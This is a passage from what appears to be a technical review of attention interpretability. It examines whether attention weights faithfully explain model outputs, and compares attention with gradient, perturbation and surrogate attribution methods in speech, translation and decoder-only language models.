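If 28 prompt words have equal weights, the factor in front is 1/27, or 0.04, for each word. For a word with a weight of 0.85, it is 5.7. Removing one word from a flat row will therefore usually have little effect, even if the model needs the words together. Shuffling a perfectly flat row or replacing it with equal weights changes nothing, so the output word for that row would always count as a failure under Moradi and colleagues' measure.

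Naming the "most attended" word can also be misleading when the attention weights are nearly equal. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated how much information the encoder vectors at each attention rank contain about a model's output. With a recurrent encoder and additive attention, vectors with higher weights tended to contain more information, which partly supports using attention as an explanation. But when the weights were nearly equal, their order did not match the order of the information.

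Fan and colleagues' story model has a different problem. Its attention rows were concentrated, but they were similar from step to step. If a model writes "breeze" at one step and "dust" at another with the same attention row, the row can't explain why the words differ. At most, it might help explain something common to the whole story.

Such a model also falls between the groups that Vashishth and colleagues distinguish. Its attention can depend on the decoder's state, as in translation, but if the rows hardly change, the weights depend mostly on the prompt and work much like the gate in a text classifier.

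### Does sparse attention help?

If diffuse attention is hard to interpret, an obvious remedy is to make the model attend to fewer words. Unlike softmax, a function called sparsemax can give weights of exactly zero. It picks the row of weights p that is closest to the scores z:

p = argmin ‖p − z‖²

The weights in p must be at least 0 and sum to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0.

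Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested sparse attention on three text classification tasks. They found that it may identify a few influential encoder vectors but not a few influential words, because each vector still contained information from much of the text. On film reviews, attention correlated less with the importance of the input words as it became sparser. Meister and colleagues suggest that restricting attention may cause the encoder to spread information over more positions.

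One of their results is unclear because they write that word importance became more spread out as attention became sparser, but the correlations in their table are negative, which would mean the opposite. The fall in the correlation with attention doesn't depend on this result.

The evidence from translation also gives little support to the idea that sparser attention is a more faithful explanation. Moradi and colleagues trained models with a penalty on attention entropy. The faithfulness score for content words stayed at 76% for German-English and fell from 78% to 73% for Czech-English. The scores for function words changed by at most one point.

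In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied classification tasks in which only a small, unknown part of the input determines the answer. They showed that an attention model can be accurate on such tasks without being interpretable, and that training methods that encourage sparsity improved interpretability. These tasks suit sparse attention because they have a small relevant part to find, which a story prompt may not have.

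*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small Transformers that add two-digit numbers, one ordinary and one sparse. Both get the sums right, but information flow in the ordinary model is highly dispersed. The sparse model first attends to the digits it has to add, and then to the carried digit only when there is one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes similar sparsity training for existing language models as a response to diffuse attention that is hard to audit.

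These results need not contradict those of Meister and colleagues. A sparse layer on top of an unrestricted encoder limits only which positions are selected, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Making self-attention sparse throughout a Transformer limits that mixing, so each position should contain information from fewer words. This probably makes the attention map more informative, although a neat pattern in an addition task is still mainly evidence of plausibility.

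### Using attribution instead

Bastings and Filippova argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) that developers who want to know which input words mattered should use saliency methods instead of attention. These methods trace a prediction back to the input words, so they can account for context mixing and the layers before and after attention, while attention weights describe only one step in between. Meister and colleagues note that training can also produce attention weights that mislead a reader about what a model relies on.

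Attribution answers the question more directly, but it can be unreliable too. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 study of saliency methods for images in which only two fully passed basic checks. Most produced similar pictures for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels, which could only guess. A saliency map can therefore look as convincing as an attention map without reflecting what the model has learned.

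Attention maps are still useful for forming hypotheses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends testing them with interventions such as ablation, which removes part of a model. For example, if a map suggests that a head retrieves a character's name from the prompt, a researcher can disable that head and see whether the name becomes less probable. It is harder to form such a specific hypothesis from a diffuse map.

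## How much of the input's influence does cross-attention capture?

Cross-attention captures a good part of the input's influence, but no study supports a precise percentage. The most direct evidence comes from speech models. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci et al., 2025) concluded that attention captures about half of the input's relevance, but it read correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 as percentages. Squaring the correlations, the usual way to turn them into shares, gives a quarter to two fifths. In language models, attention can also predict the effect of removing part of the input, if each head has its own learned weight.

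### Gradients, perturbations and surrogates

An attribution method scores each part of the input by its influence on a particular output. Gradient methods, such as the saliency scores that Ding and colleagues used for word alignment, measure the effect of a tiny change in a token's vector.

Perturbation methods make a large change, such as masking a token, and run the model again. One of them, Value Zeroing, sets the value vector of token j to zero, leaves all queries and keys alone, and measures how far the vector at position i turns:

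Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(x′ᵢ, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the original vector and x′ᵢ is the vector after the change. The score is 0 if the direction stays the same.

Surrogate methods remove many random combinations of tokens and fit a simple formula to the results:

f(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is 1 if the token is kept and 0 if it is removed, and b is a constant. The fitted w is the token's attribution score.

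These methods can disagree even when each works perfectly. Suppose a prompt mentions a warrior twice, with strengths a and b between 0 and 1, and the model's score for writing "Warrior" is the smaller of a + b and 1. Both mentions are at full strength, so a = b = 1.

| Method | Score for each mention |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Removing one mention at a time | 0 |
| Surrogate fitted to all four combinations | 0.5 |

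Neither mention is necessary when the other is present, so the first two methods assign them no credit. The surrogate also covers the case where both are missing. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one, also gives 0.5.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and the changed inputs must be similar to those the model was trained on. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe only the effect of tiny changes. Perturbations tend to fail the second because few models are trained on text with parts missing.

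### Attention and saliency in speech models

A speech-to-text model's encoder reads a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and its decoder writes a transcript or translation. Papi and colleagues studied three such models. The smallest has 125 million parameters and transcribes English. The other two, with 474 million and 878 million parameters, transcribe and translate English and Italian. They tested the models on recordings of speeches from the European Parliament.

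Papi and colleagues compared the models' attention with saliency maps from a perturbation method called SPES. SPES groups similar parts of the spectrogram, zeroes each group with probability one half, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the target prefix is held fixed. It does this 20,000 times and gives high scores to the groups whose removal changes the probabilities most. For the smallest model, computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours on one graphics processor. Producing the transcripts, which also yields the attention weights, took two and a half minutes.

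Saliency maps have a frequency axis that attention maps lack, so Papi and colleagues kept only the highest saliency value in each 40-millisecond window, the span of one encoder position. On development data, the correlation with attention was 0.572 with the highest value and 0.459 with the average. They had good reason to prefer the highest value, because it also identified the important moments better in a deletion test.

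The table shows the correlations for the smallest model.

| Decoder layer | Single heads, lowest to highest | Average of the eight heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 to 0.10 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.17 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.443 |
| 4 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.578 |
| 6 | 0.32 to 0.52 | 0.588 |

In every layer except the third, the average of the heads agreed with saliency better than the best single head did. This could be because the heads attended to different parts of the relevant sound, or because their errors cancelled out. Averaging all heads in all layers gave an agreement of 0.577, so including the weak early layers did little harm. But in translation, the same kind of average gave poor word alignments.

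The saliency maps describe the next word, but in translation the early layers align with the word just read. If they do the same here, they may look worse than they are. Papi and colleagues did not try pairing the rows with the previous word.

They also measured saliency at the encoder's output by setting encoder vectors to zero, again 20,000 times. If context mixing in the encoder partly explains why attention and input saliency disagree, attention should agree better with this second map. The table uses attention averaged over all heads and layers, and also gives the squared correlations.

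| Task and model | Correlation with input saliency | Squared | Correlation with encoder-output saliency | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription, 125M | 0.577 | 33% | 0.752 | 57% |
| English transcription, 474M | 0.633 | 40% | 0.706 | 50% |
| English transcription, 878M | 0.621 | 39% | 0.718 | 52% |
| Italian transcription, 878M | 0.544 | 30% | 0.573 | 33% |
| English to Italian, 878M | 0.551 | 30% | 0.683 | 47% |
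| Italian to English, 878M | 0.492 | 24% | 0.633 | 40% |

Attention agreed better with the encoder-output map in every case, which fits the context-mixing explanation. But some of the increase may arise because the encoder-output map already has one value per encoder position, so matching it to attention's resolution loses no detail.

### Is it half?

The paper's figures of "about 50%" for the input and 52 to 75% for the encoder output are correlations multiplied by 100, not the share of saliency that attention accounts for. With a correlation of 0.588, a straight-line prediction from attention would explain 34.6% of the variation in saliency (0.588 squared), leaving about 65% unexplained.

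The squared correlation doesn't measure the share of the input's influence that attention captures either. If attention rose with saliency along a curve instead of a straight line, the correlation would be below 1 even though each map could be worked out from the other. Random error in the saliency map, which has nothing to do with attention, also lowers the correlation. Both maps show only where in the recording the influence comes from. They don't show how much the recording matters compared with the target prefix, which measures such as ALTI+ address.

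The method also could not assess static attention maps like the one Fan and colleagues saw in their story model. To reduce the effect of attention sinks, Papi and colleagues rescaled each column of the attention map to a standard mean and variance. If every row of a map is the same, each column is constant, so there is no variation to correlate with saliency. Such a map could still accurately show which prompt words matter throughout a story.

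Deletion scores don't require interpreting a correlation. Papi and colleagues silenced the highest-ranked 5% of the recording, then the next 5%, and so on, and tracked the word error rate. A good ranking makes errors rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve, up to about 100.

| Ranking of the input, 125M model | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| Saliency, reduced to one value per moment | 52.9 |
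| Saliency at full resolution | 91.3 |

Attention scores 50 points below full saliency, but 38 of those points come from the frequency axis, which cross-attention lacks. The other 12 points are a fairer measure of how much worse attention is at finding the important moments. Even this comparison somewhat favours saliency, because SPES computes its scores by setting parts of the spectrogram to zero, as the test does. Without a score for randomly chosen moments, it is also hard to tell how far attention's 41.2 is above chance.

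In practice, the averages matter more than the headline percentage, because programs that use cross-attention to find when each word was spoken often rely on a single head or layer. These results suggest that averaging over heads would be more robust.

### Giving a teacher's maps to a student

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, judged attribution methods by how much their maps help another model. They applied eight methods to a trained translation model, the teacher, to compute maps linking each source sentence to its human translation. They trained a student from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs, building the maps into its attention scores before the softmax. They tried adding the map to the scores, multiplying the two, averaging them, and replacing the scores with the map, and found that multiplying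 usually worked best.

The table gives BLEU scores for German-English with multiplication.

| Map from the teacher | Used in the student's encoder | Used in its cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 24.7 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 28.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.5 |
| Plain gradients | 33.8 | 26.1 |
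| GradientSHAP (gradients from random starting points) | 29.1 | 21.8 |

A gain of 20 BLEU points would be unusually large for an ordinary translation system, but this student received a map computed from the human translation, even at test time. Such a map can reveal the translation's length and the order in which it uses the source words. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose this setup deliberately and use the scores only to rank the methods. Random maps lowered BLEU to 23.0, so the student needed a meaningful map to improve.

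Surprisingly, the maps helped in the encoder, where attention links source words to each other, but rarely in cross-attention, which links source words to target words as the maps do. Replacing the cross-attention scores with the teacher's attention map lowered BLEU to 15.7 for German-English, and from 40.7 to 13.7 for Arabic-English. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the encoder makes the map's information about the coming translation available to the whole sequence. In cross-attention, each row of the map corresponds to one word of the human translation, so once the student produces a different word, the later rows may no longer match its output. If this explanation is right, the failure came from how the student used the maps and is not evidence that the teacher's cross-attention was unfaithful.

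To test faithfulness more directly, they repeated the encoder experiment with the teacher's own translations in place of the human ones. The student's BLEU against the teacher's translations was 54.6 without a map, 75.4 with the attention map and 74.2 with Value Zeroing. The maps therefore contain information that helps reproduce the teacher's output, but a map can do that without identifying the words that caused the output. For example, a map that encoded the translation itself would score even higher.

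In another experiment that supports this, they trained a separate Transformer to reconstruct each method's maps and checked how often it found the three highest-scoring source words. Across methods, this success rate correlated with the student's BLEU at 0.88 to 0.97. The student benefited most from the kind of maps that Transformers produce easily, which gives attention an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

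A result with mBART, a larger teacher, bears on the difference between attention weight and contribution. Its attention map put high values on the last source token for every target word, as happens with an attention sink. Adding that map to the student's encoder scores gave 25.0 BLEU, slightly below the 26.1 without a map, while adding the Value Zeroing map gave 43.4. A sink's value vector is already short, so Value Zeroing would give the sink a low score.

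### Learning a weight for each head

Instead of asking whether attention is an explanation, one can ask how well it predicts the effect of removing text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trained a method called AT2 to make this prediction for language models without an encoder. Its score for source i, which can be a token or a sentence, is

τᵢ = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ Aᵢₗₕ

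Here Aᵢₗₕ is the attention on source i in head h of layer l, averaged over the output tokens in question. The learned coefficient θₗₕ is the same for every text, so AT2 needs to learn which heads are informative only once.

To train AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed a random half of each one's context 32 times, recording how probable the original output remained each time. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with these results. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the language model. Fitting a separate surrogate to each text takes at least 32 runs per text, so AT2 needs less computation overall after about 2,000 texts. Scoring a new text takes less than half the time of a single run.

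In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about an American football player's shortest field goal and lists his field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 puts high weights on those numbers in the source text, while other heads attend to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 gives high scores to the relevant tokens, much like a surrogate fitted to that text with 256 removals.

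Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. They removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much the output's log-probability fell. They also removed many random sets of sources and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects, called the linear datamodeling score. On both measures, AT2 consistently beat gradients and average attention, and it did about as well as separate surrogates with many removals. It did well even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

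Attention weights therefore contain much more information about influence than a plain average suggests. But AT2 is both trained and tested on removals, so its success doesn't mean that a reader can see the causes of an output in one head's map. It also adds up separate scores, so it can't represent cases like the two mentions of the warrior, where the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still there. Another limit, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, is that a model that gives almost equal probability to "cat" and "dog" will probably attend to evidence for both, although it writes only one.

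The same approach should work for cross-attention, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only models without an encoder. Applying it there would show whether weighting the heads could improve on the averages in the speech study.

### Fair tests of faithfulness

Comparisons between attribution methods also depend on the test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a test that keeps each input word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method passes if the model's output changes little, since the important words should have survived. But a method with generally high scores keeps more words, and this helps whichever words they are. These are results for film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

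| Method | Words kept on average | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat almost everything because they kept ten times as many words as Value Zeroing. Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed value π:

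(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. For example, with scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, the test keeps 1.1 words on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so it keeps 1.6 words on average, and the order of importance stays the same. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words, and the test covers a range of π values.

After this correction, attention did clearly better than chance at identifying words that are sufficient for the output. Averaged over five datasets, it scored 0.49 and 0.46 in two language models, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores and 0.51 and 0.47 for the best methods. In the reverse test, which removes the high-scoring words, attention was no better than chance, scoring 0.77 and 0.51 compared with 0.78 and 0.50 for random scores. Yet when Huang and Chan deleted words strictly in order of their scores, attention was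 among the best methods in both models. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, attention came first in the sufficiency test. Whether attention is more or less faithful than gradients therefore depends on the test and the model.

Perturbing the input also changes where the model attends, which complicates these tests. Huang and Chan therefore ran a second version that reuses the attention weights from the original text, so that only the content of the words changes. Several methods consistently did better than attention in this version, which Huang and Chan take to mean that some attended words have little effect on the output.

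Other comparisons depend just as much on the measure. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), ContextCite, a surrogate method, has the highest linear datamodeling score, but AttriBot, which removes one source at a time, is better at finding the single source whose removal matters most. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that attention-based methods beat ContextCite at tracing information in conversations with AI agents back to where it first appeared, using one computation instead of 64. That task is different from predicting what removing the information would do. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds that attention doesn't indicate whether a passage makes an answer more or less likely, unsurprisingly, since attention weights are never negative.

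Most of these tests keep the generated text fixed while they change the input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), for example, deletes parts of an image and a question in up to 20 steps but leaves the model's reasoning unchanged. This isolates the input's direct influence on each output token but misses the influence that passes through earlier output. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows the influence from the prompt through the intermediate tokens to the answer. Its attributions were more faithful than direct ones in all 40 deletion tests on two datasets, by 11% on average. A single row of cross-attention weights can't show this indirect path, which probably matters in long stories too.

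## Do decoder-only language models show the same contrast?

Decoder-only language models show at least the translation side of the contrast, since a small share of their attention heads follow the source word by word when they translate. But an average over all the heads can still look like the static map that Fan and colleagues saw in their story model. Nobody seems to have checked what the individual heads do when these models write stories. Experiments with question answering suggest that attention weights are a poorer guide when the output doesn't repeat words from the input, because a head can draw the answer from a word it attends to only weakly.

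### One sequence instead of two

A decoder-only model has no encoder and no cross-attention. The instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far form one sequence, and every layer applies masked self-attention to all of it. The weights of each row sum to 1 over the whole sequence, so the source is only a slice of the row. If S is the set of source positions, the slice holds a share of

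sₜ = Σⱼ∈S αₜⱼ

In cross-attention, the source words' share of the attention is always 1, but in a decoder-only model it can be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose a row has a weight of 0.12 on one source word, 0.05 on the other source words together and 0.83 on everything else. The largest weight in the row may well be on the instruction or the start of the text, but the top source word has 0.12 / 0.17 = 71% of the weight within the source slice. Whether the row counts as aligned depends on whether the researcher looks for the peak in the whole row or only in that slice.

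The source can have substantial influence even when it receives a low share of the attention. The rest of the weight may go to an attention sink, or to a later position that already contains information from the source.

The columns also differ, because an encoder lets every source word take in information from the whole sentence, whereas masked self-attention lets it take in only what came before. The model also predicts a next token at every source position, so a column can stand for either the word the model has just read or the word it is about to predict. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) therefore test both positions for each source word they study. In an encoder-decoder model, only the rows have this ambiguity.

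### An average map that doesn't align

*Salute the Classic* (2024) revisits the six challenges that Koehn and Knowles described in 2017, using Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version to translate German into English. With 100,000 sentence pairs and some general instruction data, it reached a BLEU score of 41.6 on a 2023 test set. To see whether its attention aligns words, they plotted the weights between "Heute gehe ich in den Park." and "Today, I'm going to the park.", averaged over all 32 layers. Nearly every English token had its largest weight on the same German token, "in".

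This resembles the pattern in story generation, although the task is translation. *Salute the Classic* concludes that extracting alignments from such a model's attention isn't feasible. It links this result to an earlier finding that language models gather information in one "anchor" token, which later tokens attend to.

The anchor can't be the whole explanation, however. "Park" comes after "in", and the mask keeps "in" from using later tokens, so the vector at "in" contains nothing about the park. A model that translates the sentence properly must get that word from "Park" or from a later position whose vector contains information about it. At least one head must therefore do something that the average doesn't show. The evidence also comes from a single sentence, averaged over a very large number of heads.

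### How averaging hides alignment

Suppose a model has 100 heads. Five follow the source closely. The other 95 put most of their weight outside the source, and at every step they give slightly more weight to "in" than to any other source word.

| Heads | Weight on the right word | Weight on "in" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 aligning heads | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 95 other heads | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.046 | 0.097 |

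"In" has the largest average weight at every step, even though the five heads align every word correctly. More generally, let p be the share of heads that align, a the lead of the right word over "in" in those heads, and b the lead of "in" in the others. The average puts the right word first only if

p × a > (1 − p) × b

With p = 0.05 and a = 0.68, b has to be below 0.036, because a weak pattern shared by most heads can outweigh a strong one in a few.

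The other heads behave the same way at every step here, so subtracting each column's average over the steps would remove their effect and make the alignment visible again. This wouldn't work if those heads varied from step to step.

Some layers show no alignment between output and source tokens. *Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models trained on parallel data* (2024) adds up the attention that each earlier token receives from the output tokens of a decoder-only translator. In layers 5, 6, 10 and 11, only the start-of-text token received any of this attention, which suggests that these layers left the output tokens' vectors unchanged. Including these layers when averaging attention adds no information about the source.

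Encoder-decoder models have a milder version of the problem. *Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention* (2019) took the source word with the largest weight in each of eight cross-attention heads and measured how probable it was as the next word to translate. On average, these words were about as probable as the model's fifth or sixth choice and far more probable than random words. The heads seem to point to several plausible ways to continue the translation, so averaging them can produce a spread-out row even when each head is quite focused.

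### Token alignment heads

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, examined individual attention heads. In every language model they studied, a small fraction of the heads mapped source-language tokens to target-language tokens. Mostly the same heads did this for different language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

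Papernotes' *Token Alignment Heads*, a third-party summary of the study, gives the details. The researchers had GPT-4o mark which source token each output token translates, and kept the links it was at least 90% confident about. While the model translated, they checked for each head whether the largest weight was on the marked source token. A head's translation score is

TS = (output tokens for which the largest weight is on the marked source token) / (output tokens with a marked source token)

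A head counts as a token alignment head if its average score is above 0.1. This threshold is low: a head that attended to a random word of a 25-word sentence would score 0.04, and a head just above the threshold misses nearly nine tokens in ten. Even so, in every model, fewer than 8% of heads passed, and only about 3% did in Mistral-7B. The heads that passed were mostly in the middle layers.

Masking these heads lowered translation quality by more than 17 BLEU points and by more than 25 points on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words. With its top 30 heads masked, Llama 3.1 8B copied the English source instead of translating it. Copying a sentence in order also requires keeping track of its place in the source, so other heads can presumably still do that. The masked heads seem to have linked each source word to its counterpart in the other language.

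Papernotes also describes how the heads developed in a model the researchers trained from scratch. Within the first 8,000 training steps, the share of token alignment heads rose to about 8%, and the chrF++ score rose from 12.6 to 45.8. The share later fell to 2.6%, but the core set of heads stayed much the same. The masking experiment is better evidence that the heads matter, because a model learns many things early in training and both figures could rise without one causing the other.

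### Other heads that matter for translation

Translation also depends on heads other than token alignment heads. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified important heads by their effect on the output instead of their attention pattern. They prompted Llama 2 to translate single English words, such as "cloud", into Chinese, and made altered prompts in which the word "Nothing" replaced the name of the target language. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for the altered prompt, and counted the head as crucial if this changed the score of the correct word by more than 1%.

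Fewer than 5% of the heads were crucial, most of them in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. Disabling them one after another greatly reduced the model's accuracy, while disabling random heads changed it by no more than 2%. Zhang and colleagues sorted the crucial heads by where they attend, using attention weights multiplied by value vectors:

- Source heads concentrate on the word to be translated.
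- Indicator heads concentrate on markers of the task, such as the names of the languages and the colon.
- Positional heads mostly attend to neighbouring tokens.

Training only 64 of the crucial heads raised the BLEU score for Chinese-English sentences from 15.6 to 21.3, compared with 20.4 for training the whole model, so these heads are important for whole sentences too. But the analysis used single-word translation, where a head that aligns looks the same as one that always attends to the same source word, so it doesn't show how many source heads would move from word to word in a sentence.

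Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied whole sentences and separated two parts of the task, writing in the right language and keeping the meaning. Their prompts contain five example translations and no instruction. To isolate the language, they replaced the example translations with correct ones in a mixture of other languages. To isolate the meaning, they replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then restored one head at a time to its average output under the intact prompts and measured

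Δ = log p(y | damaged prompt, head restored) − log p(y | damaged prompt)

where y is the correct next token. A large Δ means that the head carries information that the damaged prompt lacks.

Fewer than 1% of the heads stood out for language and fewer than 1% for meaning, and the two groups were mostly different. The overlap between the top 5% for language and the top 5% for meaning was 0.13, on a scale from 0 (no shared heads) to 1 (identical sets). When Gemma 3 12B translated from English, removing 1% of the language heads made it switch between languages within a sentence. When it translated into English, it kept writing English, but removing the meaning heads made the translations much worse.

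Lasnier and colleagues looked for the token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues had identified in a Qwen model, but did not find them. They attribute this to the different aims of the two methods. A more specific reason is likely that their method restores a head to its average output over many prompts, and an average over many sentences can't contain the particular word that comes next in one sentence. The method would therefore hardly detect a head that retrieves individual words, though it would detect one that carries a constant signal such as "write French".

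This also means that a head can be essential for translation without aligning source and target words. The target language is the same at every step, so a language head doesn't need to attend to a different source word each time, and static attention would be a sign that it is working as expected.

It is less clear how specialised the heads are. Liu and colleagues found that removing token alignment heads harmed translation more than other multilingual tasks, where the effect varied. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for heads whose output makes the correct translation more probable when the model has read the matching source sentence instead of another one. The most influential of these heads also affected how well the model produced grammatical text in a single language. Some of what the model uses to translate may therefore be used for reading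 and writing in general. The two studies selected their heads differently, so their findings needn't conflict.

### Using the heads to time a translation

In simultaneous translation, a system has to start translating before the speaker has finished. AlignAtt, which Papi and others introduced for encoder-decoder models in 2023, uses cross-attention to decide when to wait. If the largest attention weight for the next output word is on a part of the source that isn't available yet, the system stops until it has received more.

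Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, adapted the method to Gemma 4 E4B, a decoder-only model from Google. A speech recogniser supplies a transcript, which the researchers place at a known position in the prompt so that they can find the source slice. Gemma then drafts up to 16 more tokens of the translation. To choose the heads, they had GPT-5 mini align words in sample translations and kept the eight heads with the highest translation scores for each language pair. The system accepts the draft up to the first token for which

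ŝₜ ≥ N + 1

N is the number of source words available so far, and ŝₜ is the source position with the largest weight, counting from 0. The system standardises each head's weights and smooths them over neighbouring source positions before finding ŝₜ.

In 78 test prompts, the words of a draft divided their attention as follows:

| Part of the sequence | Average share of attention |
|---|---|
| Source words already available | 9% |
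| Source words not yet available | 8% |
| Other parts of the prompt, including the accepted translation | 81% |
| The draft itself | 2% |

The source received only 17% of the total attention, but that was enough to show which source word the model was translating. For the words the system accepted, the share on unavailable source words fell from 8% to 1%.

Fuxa and Macháček also measured how often attention peaked on the right source word, once with the eight chosen heads and once with all 336 heads.

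| English into | Eight chosen heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |
| Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |

Choosing the heads improved the alignments by 22 to 28 percentage points. But using all the heads still gave the right word about two thirds of the time, which is very different from the map in *Salute the Classic*. The models differ, and standardising the weights may have removed much of the background that hides alignment in a plain average. How much averaging hides alignment therefore depends on the model and on how the researcher prepares the weights.

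The better alignments hardly affected the translations. In a separate run for German, the system scored 0.879 with eight heads and 0.885 with all 336 on XCOMET-XL, an automatic quality measure on which 1 is the best score. The average delay was 1.96 seconds with eight heads and 2.06 with all 336. This makes sense if the rule depends only on whether the peak is past the end of the available source. A peak on the wrong word then leads to the same decision as long as it is on the correct side of that boundary.

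The next table compares the full system with the baseline that the organisers of a 2026 competition supplied. The delays were about 2 seconds in the fast setting and 2.6 to 3.5 seconds in the slow one.

| English into | Setting | Baseline BLEU | AlignAtt4LLM BLEU | Baseline XCOMET-XL | AlignAtt4LLM XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Fast | 22.4 | 28.8 | 0.748 | 0.875 |
| German | Slow | 26.3 | 32.6 | 0.819 | 0.902 |
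| Italian | Fast | 30.6 | 40.1 | 0.683 | 0.805 |
| Italian | Slow | 37.3 | 44.5 | 0.781 | 0.841 |
| Chinese | Fast | 40.9 | 36.0 | 0.750 | 0.743 |
| Chinese | Slow | 43.9 | 39.9 | 0.795 | 0.778 |

AlignAtt4LLM did clearly better for German and Italian and worse for Chinese. Poor alignment can't easily explain the Chinese result, because the chosen heads aligned Chinese best. Fuxa and Macháček attribute the result partly to Gemma's weaker Chinese. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain for German and Italian comes from the attention rule.

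### Where a head reads and what it writes

We can judge a translation head by whether it attends to the input word that corresponds to the output word. This is harder when the answer doesn't resemble anything in the input. Even for translation, Maka and colleagues found that how much a head usually attends to a relevant word doesn't always match how much the head affects performance. They studied cases where a clue in an earlier sentence determines the right translation, such as the gender of a pronoun. They compared a head's usual attention to that clue with the change in accuracy when they forced 99% of its attention there. They suggest that the models contain redundant heads.

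In related work from 2025, Wu and colleagues defined retrieval heads as heads that find a relevant passage in a long context and copy from it. Their test credits a head when its largest attention weight falls on a token inside the passage and the model writes that same token. This works for copying, but it misses a head that attends to one word and helps produce another.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give an example in which the correct answer is "Yuki" and the relevant words in the passage are "Eiffel Tower". They compare two heads that both read from "Eiffel Tower":

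| Head | Attention weight | Contribution to the score of "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | About 0 |
| B | 0.08 | 1.3 |

A method that looks only at attention would select head A, although head B supplies the answer. To measure this, Gema and colleagues calculate

φₜⱼ = uᵧ · (αₜⱼ Wᴼ vⱼ)

The part in brackets is the vector that position j contributes to the head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of this vector. Each output token y has a vector uᵧ, whose dot product with the model's final vector gives the token's logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability. So φ estimates how much position j directly raises or lowers the logit of y through this one head. It depends on the contribution's direction relative to uᵧ as well as its length.

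A head may also raise the score of a common word wherever it attends. To correct for this, Gema and colleagues compare the relevant passage with the rest of the text. If the passage has n of the N tokens, a head's score at one answer step is

(sum of φ inside the passage) − n / (N − n) × (sum of φ outside it)

For example, if a 20-token passage in a text of 1,020 tokens contributes 1.3 and the other 1,000 tokens contribute 5 in total, the score is 1.3 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.2. The final score is the average of this score over all steps where the model writes part of a correct answer.

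### Removing the heads

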